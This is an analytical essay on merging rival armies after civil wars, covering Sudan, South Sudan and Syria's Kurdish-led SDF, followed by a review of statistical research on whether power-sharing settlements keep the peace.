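The Addis Ababa agreement of 1972 ended Sudan's first civil war, between the government in Khartoum and the Anya Nya rebels of the south. It gave the south a regional government and called for 12,000 soldiers in the army's southern command, half of them southerners. Many of these southerners were former rebels.

After the merger, many former rebels stayed together in their own battalions and served close to home. These battalions formally belonged to the national army, but in practice they were a residual force that gave southerners some protection if Khartoum broke its word. Attempts to mix or move them caused mutinies at Akobo in 1975 and Wau in 1976. The settlement had also lost its guarantor in 1974, when Haile Selassie fell from power. His personal guarantee had helped persuade the rebels to sign.

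In 1983 President Gaafar Nimeiri ordered southern battalions to move north. Battalion 105, based in Bor, refused, and in May the army attacked it. Many of its soldiers escaped toward Ethiopia with their weapons. John Garang, an army colonel and former Anya Nya officer, joined the mutineers and became leader of the new Sudan People's Liberation Army (SPLA). Krebs and Licklider find it ironic that Nimeiri's attempt to deepen the merger, rather than a refusal to merge, brought back war (*Uniting warring armies after a civil war sounds like a good idea*, Good Authority, 2016).

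The rebellion had other causes besides the transfer order. The garrison at Bor also had a dispute over pay. Nimeiri split the south into three regions that June, which ended the self-rule promised in 1972, and he imposed Islamic law in September. The discovery of oil in the south had given Khartoum another reason to want control. Southerners might well have rebelled without the order, but it would have removed their armed protection just as Nimeiri was taking away their self-rule, and the mutiny gave the rebellion trained soldiers from the start.

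### Two armies side by side, 2005 to 2011

The second war lasted until 2005. Under the Comprehensive Peace Agreement, the SPLA's political movement governed the south for six years and shared power in Khartoum. Southerners would then vote on independence. Each side kept its own army, but the two also agreed to form the Joint Integrated Units, a planned force of almost 40,000 soldiers, half from each side. These units would become the core of a national army if the south voted to stay.

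This was mainly power-dividing. The two halves of the joint units usually lived in separate camps under their own officers, and they fought each other in the southern town of Malakal in 2006 and 2009 and in the disputed area of Abyei in 2008. These battles did not restart the wider war. Both sides still had their main armies, so neither left itself defenseless by holding back, and southern leaders had good reason to wait for the vote. In January 2011, almost 99 percent of southern voters chose independence. South Sudan became a state that July, so the two armies never had to merge.

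Separation worked less well for the thousands of SPLA fighters from South Kordofan and Blue Nile, two states that remained in Sudan. In May 2011, when they were about to lose the protection of the main southern army, Khartoum demanded that they disarm or move south. War broke out in South Kordofan in June and in Blue Nile in September.

*The Possible Role and Risk of Power-Sharing in Sudan* (Ladley, 2024) discusses a broader criticism by the scholar Sharath Srinivasan. He argues that mediators dealt only with the war between north and south and gave most of the power to two armed organizations, which left little room for civilian politics and ignored Sudan's other conflicts. He also argues that peace in the south freed Khartoum's troops to fight elsewhere, above all in Darfur in the west. The Darfur war began in 2003, before the final agreement, so the agreement did not start it. But the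 criticism helps explain how two armed parties could keep a bargain with each other while wars continued around them.

### How South Sudan's army split in 2013

The SPLA's largest rival in the south was the South Sudan Defence Forces, a group of militias that Khartoum had armed. Its fighters were mainly Nuer, while Dinka dominated the SPLA. In January 2006 the SPLA's leader, Salva Kiir, brought the militias into his army. Their leader, Paulino Matip, became the SPLA's deputy commander, and many of his fighters joined in groups under their own officers.

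The deal probably spared the south another war before its independence vote, but it was expensive. Kiir won commanders over with ranks and salaries, which the government funded almost entirely from oil revenue. In 2012 the government stopped oil production in a dispute with Sudan over transit fees and lost most of its income. *South Sudan and the Four Dimensions of Power-Sharing* argues that the country's peace processes became a bargain among leaders over patronage, even though the 2005 and 2015 agreements both combined political, territorial, military and economic power-sharing.

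In July 2013 Kiir dismissed his vice president, Riek Machar, a Nuer who wanted to replace him as party leader. On December 15 fighting broke out within the presidential guard in Juba, the capital. Kiir called it a coup attempt, which Machar denied. Security forces then killed Nuer civilians in the city. Nuer commanders in other towns rebelled, and many of their soldiers followed them despite seven years in the merged army.

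Kiir also had a residual force of Dinka fighters, whom he had recruited from his home region outside the army's normal command. Machar had lost his office and could expect to grow weaker, while Kiir faced a challenge to his leadership of the party. The war therefore began as a struggle for power between politicians, not as a dispute over a merger. Bloc integration made that struggle far more dangerous, because each politician could call on whole units.

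### Two forces in one capital, 2016

A peace agreement in August 2015 made Machar vice president again. The two sides were to keep separate armies at first and unify them within 18 months. Most government troops were supposed to leave Juba, while Machar could bring about 1,400 soldiers for his protection.

Machar returned to Juba in April 2016, although many more government troops remained in and around the city than the agreement allowed. On July 8, while Kiir and Machar were meeting in the presidential palace, their bodyguards began shooting at each other outside. Over the next few days government forces used tanks and helicopters to drive Machar's men out of Juba, and Machar fled the country. UN peacekeepers in the city did not separate the two forces.

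Machar's guard was large enough to fight a battle but too small to win it. A larger guard might have deterred an attack, but it would have made Kiir more afraid of a coup. Machar might have been safer staying away until a neutral force controlled the capital, but then he could not have taken part in the government.

### The unified force promised in 2018

In September 2018 the parties signed a new agreement that provided for a unified force of 83,000 soldiers, police and other security personnel. They were to train the force within eight months, before forming a government together. Kiir and Machar formed the government in February 2020 without the unified force.

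Kiir's side and the opposition did not agree on how to divide the senior command posts until April 2022, when Kiir's side got 60 percent and the opposition 40 percent. The first large group of trainees graduated that August, but the government deployed few of them. Both sides had sent many new recruits to the training camps while keeping experienced troops elsewhere. Kiir still had his presidential guard and a powerful National Security Service, and Machar's commanders still had fighters in the countryside.

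Delaying the merger in South Sudan helped Kiir, although a slow merger should in theory frighten the weaker side less than a sudden one. Kiir controlled the oil money and could pay Machar's commanders to change sides one at a time, so Machar's army grew weaker without ever joining a national one.

In March 2025 a Nuer militia overran an army garrison in the town of Nasir. The government blamed Machar and put him under house arrest, and in September it charged him with murder, treason and crimes against humanity. He denied the charges. Uganda sent troops to support Kiir, so the most capable outside force in the country was allied with one side. The parties had already postponed elections to December 2026 and extended the transition to February 2027, but when their partnership collapsed in 2025, the country still lacked the unified army that should have existed before the first vote.

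### Two years or ten: Sudan in 2023

Sudan's next war was between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), which had governed together. The RSF developed from militias the government had used in Darfur. President Omar al-Bashir made it a separate force, partly to protect himself from the army. In 2019 the army, led by Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the RSF, led by Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, overthrew him. They then shared power with civilians until October 2021, when they seized full control.

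Ladley thinks the generals staged the second coup because they were certain to lose power in elections. According to an analysis that Ladley quotes, the transitional documents also offered the armed forces no incentive to give up their businesses and authority. Negotiators had discussed an amnesty but dropped it because protesters would have rejected it. South Africa's officers, by contrast, received amnesty and kept their jobs. An amnesty might not have been enough for Sudan's generals, however.

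In December 2022 the two generals and 40 civilian representatives signed a Framework Agreement for a new transition. It called for a single professional army, limited the military's business activities to defense, and allowed the civilian head of state to be commander in chief. But the signatories still had to decide how quickly the RSF would join the army. The army wanted to complete the merger in about two years, while the RSF wanted ten.

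The army's schedule would soon have taken away the force that made Dagalo one of Sudan's two most powerful men. The RSF's schedule would have given him a decade to recruit, buy weapons and earn money from gold, so Burhan could reasonably fear that the RSF would end up the stronger force. A slower change usually reduces the danger of war, but this assumes that both sides agree on who is becoming weaker, and in Sudan each timetable threatened a different side.

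They also disagreed over who would command the RSF in the meantime. The army wanted to command it, which would have put it under Burhan. Dagalo wanted to answer directly to the civilian head of state. This mattered at least as much as how long the merger would take. If Burhan had been able to replace the RSF's officers and move its units from the start, a ten-year schedule would have given Dagalo little protection. But if the RSF had answered only to a civilian head of state with no troops, it would in effect have remained independent.

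The parties missed two dates in early April 2023 for signing a final deal, as well as an April 11 deadline for naming a prime minister. Both forces were bringing in troops, and the RSF moved men close to an air base at Merowe, north of Khartoum. War began on April 15, and each side accused the other of firing first. RSF units were already stationed throughout the capital, near the army's headquarters, the airport and the presidential palace, so either side could hope to gain much from a surprise attack.

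Ladley doubts that the timetable was the real cause. Ladley thinks the RSF more likely fought to keep Darfur's gold, which provided it with money and weapons, and that it knew the United Arab Emirates would support it. The Emirates deny arming the RSF. Ladley attributes the Emirates' support to the army's links with the Islamists who had governed under Bashir. Many Sudanese civilians accuse these Islamists of pushing for war to stop the transition.

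These explanations overlap with the dispute over the merger. Dagalo could hardly have kept control of the gold without his own army, so the merger threatened his income as well as his command. Foreign support made war look more winnable. Krebs and Licklider argue that distrust usually causes both failed mergers and new wars, which fits the two generals' rivalry. Still, the army and the RSF had coexisted for almost ten years before anyone tried to set a date for ending the RSF's independence. The negotiations forced both generals to settle an existing rivalry within a few weeks, with their troops already in the same city.

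By late 2025 the army had recaptured Khartoum and the RSF held the capitals of all five Darfur states. A new agreement would therefore have to merge two armies that each controlled a large part of the country.

### Syria: one bloc or separate soldiers

When rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) controlled Syria's northeast. This Kurdish-led coalition had been the main American partner against the Islamic State since 2015 and had its own civilian administration. On March 10, 2025, SDF commander Mazloum Abdi and Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, agreed to bring the SDF and its administration into the state by the end of the year.

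The agreement did not specify what would happen to SDF units. Syria in Transition's *SDF integration is turning into a regional headache* (2025) describes the agreement as "effectively stillborn" because it was too vague to carry out. The SDF wanted to enter the army as a bloc, while the government wanted SDF fighters to join individually and serve in regular units.

The government had not asked this of its other former allies and rivals. The European Union's asylum agency (EUAA) reports that armed factions entered the new army largely intact and kept their internal command structures. According to the Washington Institute's *The SDF's Approach to Integration Talks in Syria*, observers believe that several divisions formed from Turkish-backed groups still answer mainly to their old commanders. SDF leaders could therefore see that factions could join as blocs, and that some of the blocs already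 in the army had fought them.

The government had reasons to treat the SDF differently. It believed that the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), which had fought Turkey for decades, controlled the SDF's decisions. The SDF also had its own territory, oil and a rival government. Turkey publicly demanded that SDF fighters join the army as individuals, although the Washington Institute reports that senior Turkish officials were more flexible in private.

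Kurdish leaders had reason to fear disarmament, because their own army was the best protection Kurds had if the new government turned on them. In 2025 violence killed more than 1,400 people on Syria's coast, where many of the Alawite minority live, and more than 1,100 in the mainly Druze province of Suwayda. The government had also held a national dialogue and issued a constitutional declaration without properly consulting the SDF.

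The two sides came close to agreement at least once. Arab Center Washington DC's *Syria's Fragile Integration* describes an American-brokered deal in October 2025 that would have let SDF units keep their own command structures within the army. Lister (2026), in *Integration or conflict in northeastern Syria*, says Abdi could not get his movement to carry it out. In Lister's account, Abdi repeatedly left constructive talks for long internal consultations that produced nothing or new conditions, and PKK figures pressed him not to commit. Much of this account comes from mediators and government officials, who had an interest in blaming the SDF.

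Al Majalla's *How the US got the SDF to capitulate to Damascus* argues that both sides were stalling. The government expected Washington to gradually distance itself from the SDF. The SDF expected the government to get stuck in fighting elsewhere, and hoped for support from Israel and the American military. Each side therefore thought it would get better terms by waiting.

### The fighting and new terms of January 2026

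On January 4, 2026, four days after the deadline, the two sides discussed a plan. The SDF would have entered as three divisions and two special brigades, one of women and one for counterterrorism. It would have named their commanders by January 15, and any the ministry had not rejected by February 1 would have been accepted automatically. The SDF would then have submitted its fighters' names in batches for security checks, and the process would have ended on August 1.

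Under this plan, the SDF's commanders would have gained official ranks about six months before the ministry finished checking their soldiers. The talks broke down partway through the meeting. Fighting began in the Kurdish districts of Aleppo on January 6. The government controlled the districts within days and then moved its troops east.

The SDF was large, but it was itself a merged force, and much of it broke away when another side looked likely to win. Al Majalla estimates that it had between 70,000 and 100,000 fighters, about 70 percent of them Arabs. Sharaa's government had been courting Arab tribes in the east, and on January 17 and 18 their members in the SDF changed sides. Lister calculates that the SDF lost about 80 percent of its territory in 24 hours. It also lost ten of its 13 large oil and gas facilities, and oil had provided most of its revenue.

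For years the American presence had protected the SDF from its enemies, but the United States now preferred the government in Damascus and did not rescue its old partner. The US envoy, Tom Barrack, told Abdi that "we will not fire a single bullet for you", according to Al Majalla. A guarantor with a strong interest in one outcome can decide that a different side serves that interest better.

On January 18, Abdi accepted terms he had resisted for ten months. Rudaw's *Damascus, SDF sign second integration agreement, halt fighting* (2026) gives the full text. SDF members would join the defense and interior ministries "on an individual basis" after security checks. The government would take over two provinces immediately, along with all border crossings and oil fields. Abdi then went to Damascus and, according to Lister, asked for authority over the lost provinces, and fighting resumed.

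A further agreement on January 30 gave the SDF better terms. It allowed a division of three SDF brigades in the northeast and a fourth brigade, under an Aleppo command, in Kobani, a Kurdish town farther west. The army would stay outside the towns, where local security forces would remain. Al Majalla reports that President Donald Trump had called Sharaa twice that week to urge him to keep the ceasefire, and that members of Congress were pressing for the Kurds to be protected. The government also wanted to avoid fighting in Kurdish areas, where it could expect far more resistance than in Arab ones. Because of these pressures, the SDF got a smaller version of the bloc integration it had wanted.

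### From four brigades to dissolution

The merger continued without another large battle. In March Sipan Hamo, who had commanded the SDF's main Kurdish component, became deputy defense minister for the east. In April, according to the EUAA, the two sides were still arguing about officers' ranks and how much of its command structure the SDF could keep. In early May the authorities declared the four brigades integrated, but Kurdistan24's *From Battlefields to Brigades* described the process as partial and uneven.

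The New Arab's *Security first, politics later* (2026) reported in July that about 5,000 fighters had joined the defense ministry and another 4,000 people had joined the interior ministry's security forces. The January plan had provided for about 22,000 fighters in the four brigades, so the defense ministry had taken in less than a quarter of them. The ministry refused the SDF's women fighters, many of whom had years of combat experience, and offered them police or administrative work instead.

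On August 25 Abdi announced in the presidential palace that the SDF no longer existed as a military force. Xinhua's *Syria's Kurdish-led group announces dissolution* (2026) noted that he and Sharaa were still negotiating the dissolution in early August. On August 28 Sharaa made Abdi a presidential adviser, according to Middle East Forum's *The Commander Who Smashed ISIS Just Surrendered to Syria's Ex–Al-Qaeda President*.

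The state news agency SANA presented this as the end of an orderly process. Its timeline, *From agreement to dissolution* (Alalouni, 2026), describes January as the month when "integration moves into implementation". Its January section covers the decree on Kurdish rights and the ceasefire but leaves out the government's offensive. A Reuters report in the Straits Times, *Syria's Kurdish-led SDF dissolves as part of integration with Damascus* (2026), puts the offensive immediately before the deal. That sequence explains much better why Abdi accepted terms he had rejected earlier.

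Accounts of what changed in practice also differ. Hürriyet Daily News' *Syrian gov't sends more forces to Hasakah after SDF dissolution* reported that more than 100 members of the government's security forces entered central Hasakah, the provincial capital, on September 1. Arab News' *Syrian official to Asharq Al-Awsat* (2026) reported that a Syrian official said a few days later that integration was moving toward completion. But SyriaUntold's *How are the Kurds of Qamishli experiencing the Integration process* (2026) found that people in Qamishli, the largest mainly Kurdish city, would probably say the SDF still controls it. Flags and portraits of dead Kurdish fighters remain on display there, and the central government has only a symbolic presence.

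The former SDF units also remain near home. *Hasakah Brigade* (2026), by the pro-Kurdish news agency ANHA, describes one as the third brigade of the army's Second Corps, with all three of its bases in Hasakah province.

In November government supporters tried to reach Qamishli for a rally demanding full state control of the province. State security forces turned them back, according to McKeever (2026), in *This Week in Northern Syria [44.2026]*. Channels sympathetic to the SDF then shared video of masked Kurdish gunmen, without identifying badges, driving through Arab districts of the city. The video does not show who commanded them, but it suggests that some armed Kurds still operate outside the official forces. The state's decision to stop its own supporters is more encouraging, since a clash could have drawn in the brigades.

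### Integration or absorption?

The rejected plan of January 4 would have completed the merger on August 1, and the SDF dissolved on August 25, so the war hardly changed the date. It did reduce the terms from three divisions and two special brigades to one division and a separate brigade, and the SDF lost most of its territory and oil.

Syria is therefore mainly a case of one side absorbing the other after their relative strength changed. Sharaa commands the army, and Kurdish leaders cannot veto how he uses it. They also have little political power to compensate. The SDF boycotted the parliamentary elections in the northeast, and the Kurds whom Sharaa appointed to parliament came from the SDF's opponents. The ANC's fighters in South Africa also joined a stronger army, but their party was about to govern the country, whereas Syria's Kurds are a minority and cannot expect to gain control through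 elections.

The absorption is incomplete because the brigades' soldiers still serve together near their homes and several former SDF commanders hold official posts. This arrangement probably made the deal acceptable to fighters who would not have joined as individuals. It also means the peace since January does not yet show whether these fighters would obey an order that threatened Kurdish interests.

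An analyst told The New Arab that the government would probably "eventually revise the terms" and impose more central control. If it orders the Hasakah Brigade to leave Hasakah, or breaks it up among other units, its soldiers will have to choose whether to obey or rebel, as the soldiers at Bor did in 1983. Garang's men could retreat to a friendly Ethiopia. The brigade's soldiers would be in a weaker position, because Turkey lies to the north and Washington now supports Damascus. That makes a large rebellion less likely, but gives the government less reason to keep the brigades as they are.

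## What statistical studies of many settlements found

The Syrian government has fought no large battle with former SDF fighters since January 2026, but a single case can't show what would have happened without the deal. Researchers try to get around this by comparing many settlements, with and without power-sharing, to see which ones lasted. Their results differ widely, partly because some studies record what the parties signed and others record what they did, and because definitions of failure range from one death in a month to a new civil war.

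### More kinds of sharing, longer peace

In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Hartzell and Hoddie studied the 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They counted how many of the four kinds of power-sharing (political, territorial, military and economic) each settlement specified. Because some settlements were decades old and others very recent, they used survival analysis, which estimates the risk that peace breaks down in each period among the settlements that have held until then. The more kinds of power-sharing a settlement specified, the more likely peace was to last.

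Hartzell and Hoddie (2007), in *Crafting Peace*, explain this by what each side fears. Where coups are common, a group with cabinet seats but no share of the army still has reason to fear one. Each further kind of sharing protects against another threat, and because it requires leaders to give up some power, it is also further evidence that they want peace. Angola's agreements contained few or no such arrangements and soon collapsed. The Philippine government's 1996 agreement with the Moro National Liberation Front, a rival of the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, contained all four kinds and held.

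Counting how many of the four kinds of sharing a settlement includes is a crude measure. An agreement with regional self-rule and a share of oil revenue scores higher than one that merges the whole army and does nothing else. The measure also counts power-dividing and power-sharing together, so it can't show which works better. And only 13 of the 38 settlements failed, which is little evidence for separating the effects of each kind.

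### Signed promises and completed mergers

A researcher who records only what the parties signed would put South Sudan's 2018 agreement in the same category as South Africa's merger, although South Sudan deployed little of its promised force.

Hoddie and Hartzell (2003), in *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements*, studied what happened after 16 agreements to share or divide military power were signed from 1980 to 1996. Peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties carried out the military terms in full.

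Jarstad and Nilsson (2008), in *From Words to Deeds*, did the same for political and territorial terms, using agreements from 1989 to 2004. Of the 83 agreements, 70 provided for power-sharing. Carrying out political terms made no significant difference to the risk that the signatories would fight again, but carrying out military or territorial terms greatly reduced it. They argue that leaders give up little by granting a cabinet post but a lot by merging armies or handing over a region, so leaders who don't want peace are less likely to take those larger steps.

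The estimated effect is implausibly large. A hazard ratio compares the risk of failure in two groups, so a ratio of 0.5 means half the risk. For completed military terms the ratio was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Statistical software typically produces a number this close to zero when no case in a group fails. The result therefore means that peace held in the cases observed, not that a completed merger makes war impossible. South Sudan's army absorbed its largest rival in 2006, after the study's period, but split in 2013. Only nine agreements in the study had military terms alone, so the effect of these terms is also hard to separate from the effects of other terms.

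Completed mergers can also appear to help keep the peace because they take time. Suppose that 100 settlements each have a 20 percent chance of failing in any year, and that merging the armies takes two years and has no effect on peace. After two years, 64 settlements have survived and completed their mergers. After five years, about 33 of those 64 are still at peace, compared with none of the 36 that failed before finishing. A researcher who compared these two groups would wrongly conclude that peace depends on merging the armies.

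Jarstad and Nilsson guard against this error by counting terms as carried out only once the parties have completed them. In the example, the yearly risk would then be 20 percent both before and after the merger, and the false effect would disappear. But this does not correct for goodwill. Leaders who want peace are more likely to finish a merger and less likely to go back to war, whether or not the merger itself helps.

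If a completed merger mainly shows that leaders already wanted peace, a merger that outsiders pay or force reluctant leaders to complete might not work as well. Hoddie and Hartzell nevertheless recommend that outside parties and donors help carry out military terms. In Bosnia, outsiders did much more than help, so the leaders' compliance is weak evidence of their intentions.

Ottmann and Vüllers (2014), in *The Power-Sharing Event Dataset (PSED)*, collected data that distinguish promises of power-sharing from its practice. The data cover peace agreements signed between 1989 and 2006 and track each government and its former rebels for five years, or until violence returns. They record when the parties promised, set up, changed or abolished an arrangement. A first analysis found that promises and practices affect whether violence returns differently, so results about signed terms cannot be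 substituted for results about working institutions.

### When easier conflicts get the deals

Selection bias arises when the conflicts in which parties share power differ from other conflicts in ways that also affect peace. Suppose that 50 conflicts are easy to settle and 50 are hard. The easy ones stay peaceful 80 percent of the time and the hard ones 40 percent, whether or not the parties share power. The parties share power in 40 of the easy conflicts and 10 of the hard ones.

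| | Easy conflicts still at peace | Hard conflicts still at peace | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| With power-sharing | 32 of 40 | 4 of 10 | 36 of 50 (72%) |
| Without power-sharing | 8 of 10 | 16 of 40 | 24 of 50 (48%) |

Power-sharing has no effect on the chance of peace, although it seems to raise it by 24 percentage points. The apparent effect disappears if the researcher compares easy conflicts only with easy ones and hard conflicts only with hard ones.

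The bias can also make power-sharing look harmful when it helps. Suppose that mediators concentrate on hard conflicts, so that 40 hard ones and 10 easy ones adopt power-sharing, and that it now raises the chance of peace by 10 percentage points in both groups. Of the 50 conflicts with power-sharing, 29 stay peaceful, compared with 36 of the 50 without it.

The direction of the bias probably depends on which cases are compared. Among negotiated settlements, such as those Hartzell and Hoddie studied, enemies who are more willing to cooperate may agree to more kinds of power-sharing. But in a comparison of all countries, agreements are concentrated where violence is worst.

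One way to correct for selection is to find an instrument, something that makes power-sharing more likely but has no other connection with peace. Cammett and Malesky (2012), in *Power-Sharing in Post-Conflict Societies*, used the tendency of countries to copy their neighbors' electoral systems. They found that peace lasted longer under closed-list proportional representation, in which people vote for a party and the party chooses who takes its seats. The weakness of this instrument is that neighbors can affect peace in other ways, such as by sheltering rebels. Wucherpfennig, in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, knew of only one other study of power-sharing that used an instrument. That study covered 167 ethnic groups in former British and French colonies and relied on differences in how the two empires had governed.

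### Violence in the months after an agreement

In *Building Bridges to Peace*, Mueller and Rauh (2023) corrected for selection by comparing countries that faced similar risks. Their data contain more than 440 power-sharing agreements from 1989 to 2020. Of these, 73 were comprehensive, meaning that the parties tried to settle the main issues of the conflict together. Almost 90 percent of the agreements did not stop political violence completely, but this figure alone doesn't measure their effect, because countries sign them in dangerous times. About 6 percent of countries at the highest level of predicted violence signed a power-sharing agreement in the following three months, compared with almost none at the median level.

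Mueller and Rauh measured risk with a computer model that forecasts violence over the next 12 months from past violence. For comparison, they picked dates in other countries, or at other times, when the forecasts were similar but no agreement followed. They then compared the change in violence after agreements with the change after the comparison dates. If violence occurred in 80 percent of months before an agreement and 60 percent afterward, while the figure in the comparison group fell from 80 to 74 percent, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 20 − 6 = 14 percentage points.

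The table shows their average estimates for periods of different lengths. The percentages for deaths are approximate conversions from a logarithmic scale.

| Months before and after | All agreements: months with any deaths | All agreements: number of deaths | Comprehensive: months with any deaths | Comprehensive: number of deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | −2.1 points | −13% | −6.9 points | −33% |
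| 12 | −8.6 points | −29% | −14.3 points | −52% |
| 18 | −12.3 points | −35% | −14.0 points | −59% |

For all agreements taken together, the six-month estimates could easily be due to chance, and the others are significant only at the 10 percent level. For comprehensive agreements, the 12-month and 18-month estimates are significant at the 1 percent level. The effect of comprehensive agreements grew over time. By the end of the 12-month window, they had reduced the share of months with deaths by about 20 percentage points and the number of deaths by about 60 percent. Economic Policy's *Power-sharing agreements*, a summary for general readers, gives these two figures for power-sharing agreements as a whole, which makes the average deal look more effective than it was.

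In an earlier working paper, Mueller and Rauh used different methods and estimated that power-sharing agreements reduced the occurrence of violence by 8 percent and its intensity by 18 percent on average. The size of the estimated effect therefore depends a good deal on the method, but both versions report a reduction.

Selection could still explain part of the lower violence after agreements, because exhausted enemies may sign when they are about to stop fighting anyway. Mueller and Rauh tested this with a second forecast that also used millions of news articles, and it still predicted more violence than occurred after agreements. That makes it less likely that the fighting was already about to end, although commanders know things about their own intentions that newspapers don't report.

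The main estimates also use only periods without a second agreement, which could favor deals that worked. When Mueller and Rauh included agreements that the parties soon replaced, violence still fell substantially. The parties replaced more than a third of comprehensive agreements within 18 months where the predicted risk was above the median, and fewer than a fifth elsewhere.

These results cover only the first year and a half, and most returns to civil war happen later. Berg (2020), in *Civil–Military Relations and Civil War Recurrence*, reports that roughly two thirds of the civil wars that ended and restarted between 1960 and 2012 restarted after at least three years of peace, and that the average was 4.5 years. Mueller and Rauh therefore provide good evidence that comprehensive agreements save lives soon after signing, but much less evidence that they prevent recurrence. Their results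 also don't show how much the army provisions contributed, because all comprehensive agreements dealt with the security sector in some way and most contained many other provisions.

### Do outside troops explain the peace?

Agreements often bring peacekeepers, who might account for the apparent effect of the agreements. Mueller and Rauh found that peacekeeping rose sharply after comprehensive agreements. But when they controlled for the number of troops, the budget or the presence of a mission, the estimated effect of the agreements hardly changed. They found only weak evidence that peacekeeping had an effect of its own. Jarstad and Nilsson found no direct effect of peacekeeping.

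This does not refute Walter's argument that settlements need a guarantor. A peacekeeping force that depends on the parties' consent may be unable to punish them, and troop counts don't distinguish it from one that can. The United Nations may also send more troops to the most dangerous places, which would hide some of their effect. But the studies suggest that sending peacekeepers is not enough to match the success Walter found in guaranteed settlements.

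### How often settlements fail, and whether victory is safer

According to Henne (2014), in *Journal Study*, Ottmann and Vüllers's data contain 111 power-sharing agreements, and fighting between the government and the rebels resumed after 55 of them. Most of the agreements were in Africa, but Asia had the highest failure rate, at 71 percent. All nine in Europe and all five in the Americas held. Signing an agreement therefore often did not end the war. These figures don't show whether power-sharing helped, because they include no comparison with similar conflicts without it.

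Studies disagree about whether peace lasts longer after a settlement or a military victory. In *Peace through Security*, Toft counted 117 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 2000 and concluded that victories, especially by rebels, produced the most durable peace. Hartzell and Hoddie's count of wars that ended between 1945 and 1999 suggests the opposite.

| How the war ended | Fighting resumed, Hartzell and Hoddie | War recurred, Toft |
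|---|---:|---:|
| Military victory | 32 of 55 (58%) | 10 of 81 (12%) |
| Negotiated settlement | 13 of 38 (34%) | 7 of 24 (29%) |
| Truce, ceasefire or stalemate | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

The two counts give nearly the same failure rate for negotiated settlements but different rates for victories. Toft includes colonial wars, in which a defeated empire could withdraw, but there were only ten. Even if all ten ended in victory and none recurred, leaving them out would raise Toft's failure rate for victories only to 10 of 71, or 14 percent. The difference more likely comes from how the two counts define a war's end and its recurrence. Hartzell and Hoddie counted any renewed fighting, while Toft included only wars that killed an average of at least 1,000 people a year in battle.

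Toft also estimated the risk of recurrence while controlling for the number of deaths, the length of the war, outside intervention, and whether the sides fought over territory or belonged to different ethnic, religious or cultural groups. At any given time, peace after a negotiated settlement was about 2.9 times as likely to fail as peace after other endings. The risk was greatest where a settlement ended a war between groups with different identities, as in most of the cases in earlier sections.

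These controls leave out how close either side was to winning. Wars end in victory when one side is strong enough to win, and the loser is often too weak to fight again. Many wars that end in a settlement are stalemates. Letting them continue might not have produced a quick victory, and it would have cost more lives. By Hartzell and Hoddie's count, wars that ended in victory killed an average of 170,706 people in battle, about twice as many as those that ended in a settlement. Researchers also disagree about which side's victory is more stable. Wucherpfennig notes that Toft finds rebel victories the most stable, while another study favors government victories.

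Toft's explanation, which is more useful than the ranking, is that settlements reward former enemies for cooperating but seldom include a credible threat to harm whoever breaks the deal. This explanation is compatible with power-sharing, as long as each side or an outsider can punish a breach.

### Merging the armies

Studies of merged armies are less favorable than studies that count kinds of power-sharing. *Rebel-Military Integration and Civil War Termination* (Glassmyer and Sambanis, 2008) was the first systematic study of agreements to bring rebels into a national army. It found no significant effect on peace in the short or long term. Krebs and Licklider later concluded much the same from their eleven cases.

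Glassmyer and Sambanis attribute the lack of a significant effect partly to poorly designed agreements that the parties did not fully carry out. They also think that military integration works more by giving fighters an income than by making each side feel secure. South Sudan's merger, which depended on oil money, fits that account. Some mergers may still be useful, because "military integration" covers very different policies. If some help while others do harm, the average effect can be close to zero.

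Margit Bussmann studied 77 post-conflict societies, including Bosnia, Burundi, Lebanon, South Africa and Sudan. She found that civil war was more likely to recur where rebel forces remained separate during military integration and where the military played an important part in the economy. Sudan had both problems before 2023, because the Rapid Support Forces kept their own command and earned money from gold.

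Distrust may explain some of Bussmann's result, since factions that expect betrayal insist on keeping their forces apart. Ordering them to mix their forces at once could start a new war, as happened at Bor in 1983. The result therefore supports mixing forces as a goal more than it supports setting a deadline.

Berg studied the broader question of how postwar governments control their armies. An army can contribute to a new war by shutting out rival factions, which then recruit rebels, or by using its control of resources to challenge the government. Repression by the army can also turn a small rebellion into a large one. Berg found that the risk of war was lower where officers came from diverse groups and civilians had strong oversight of the army. This helps explain why formal quotas may achieve less than expected, as Burundi's did under a president who controlled promotions.

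### Guaranteed seats or limits on government

Gates, Graham and colleagues (2016) questioned whether giving each group a share of power keeps the peace. In *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace*, they compared three types of institution. Inclusive institutions give groups guaranteed seats or a voice in particular decisions. Dispersive institutions give power to regions. Constraining institutions limit what any government can do, for example through independent courts and protection for religious freedom. Only the constraining institutions reduced the risk that a civil war would begin or recur.

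Two of the researchers, Benjamin Graham and Yonatan Lupu, explained the result in Good Authority. Their data cover 180 countries over 35 years. Guaranteed seats protect leaders, who can still use their offices to repress ordinary people. That repression makes people more willing to join a rebellion. Courts and civil liberties protect the people a rebel leader would need to recruit. But leaders negotiating a settlement want seats for themselves and have little interest in limiting their own power. The seats that persuade them to stop fighting may therefore be worse than courts and civil liberties at preventing the next war.

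Selection bias is a serious problem for this comparison. Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*, found that inclusive institutions are common in post-conflict states, while constraining ones are rare in countries with current or recent civil wars and common in electoral democracies. Peaceful democracies may have independent courts because they are peaceful. Mueller and Rauh found a similar pattern when they compared each country with its own past. Violence fell most when access to justice improved, and much less when elections became freer. Fixed differences between countries can't explain a result from this kind of comparison, but Mueller and Rauh do not treat it as proof that better courts caused the peace.

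Guaranteed seats may also work only when leaders respect them. *Power Sharing* (Bormann, Cederman, Gates, Graham, Strøm and colleagues, 2019) combined data on formal rules with data on which ethnic groups held power in practice. Inclusive and dispersive rules affected the risk of ethnic conflict mostly by leading groups to share power in practice. This is more favorable to guaranteed seats than the 2016 result, but it does not suggest that they help a faction whose ministers hold titles without influence.

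### Coups or rebellions

Including a rival can be dangerous for a ruler, because a faction with ministers and officers in the capital is in a good position to stage a coup, which can succeed overnight. A faction outside the government has to start a rebellion, often far from the capital, that may take years to threaten the ruler. The political scientist Philip Roessler argued that rulers therefore exclude rivals they fear, even though exclusion makes civil war more likely.

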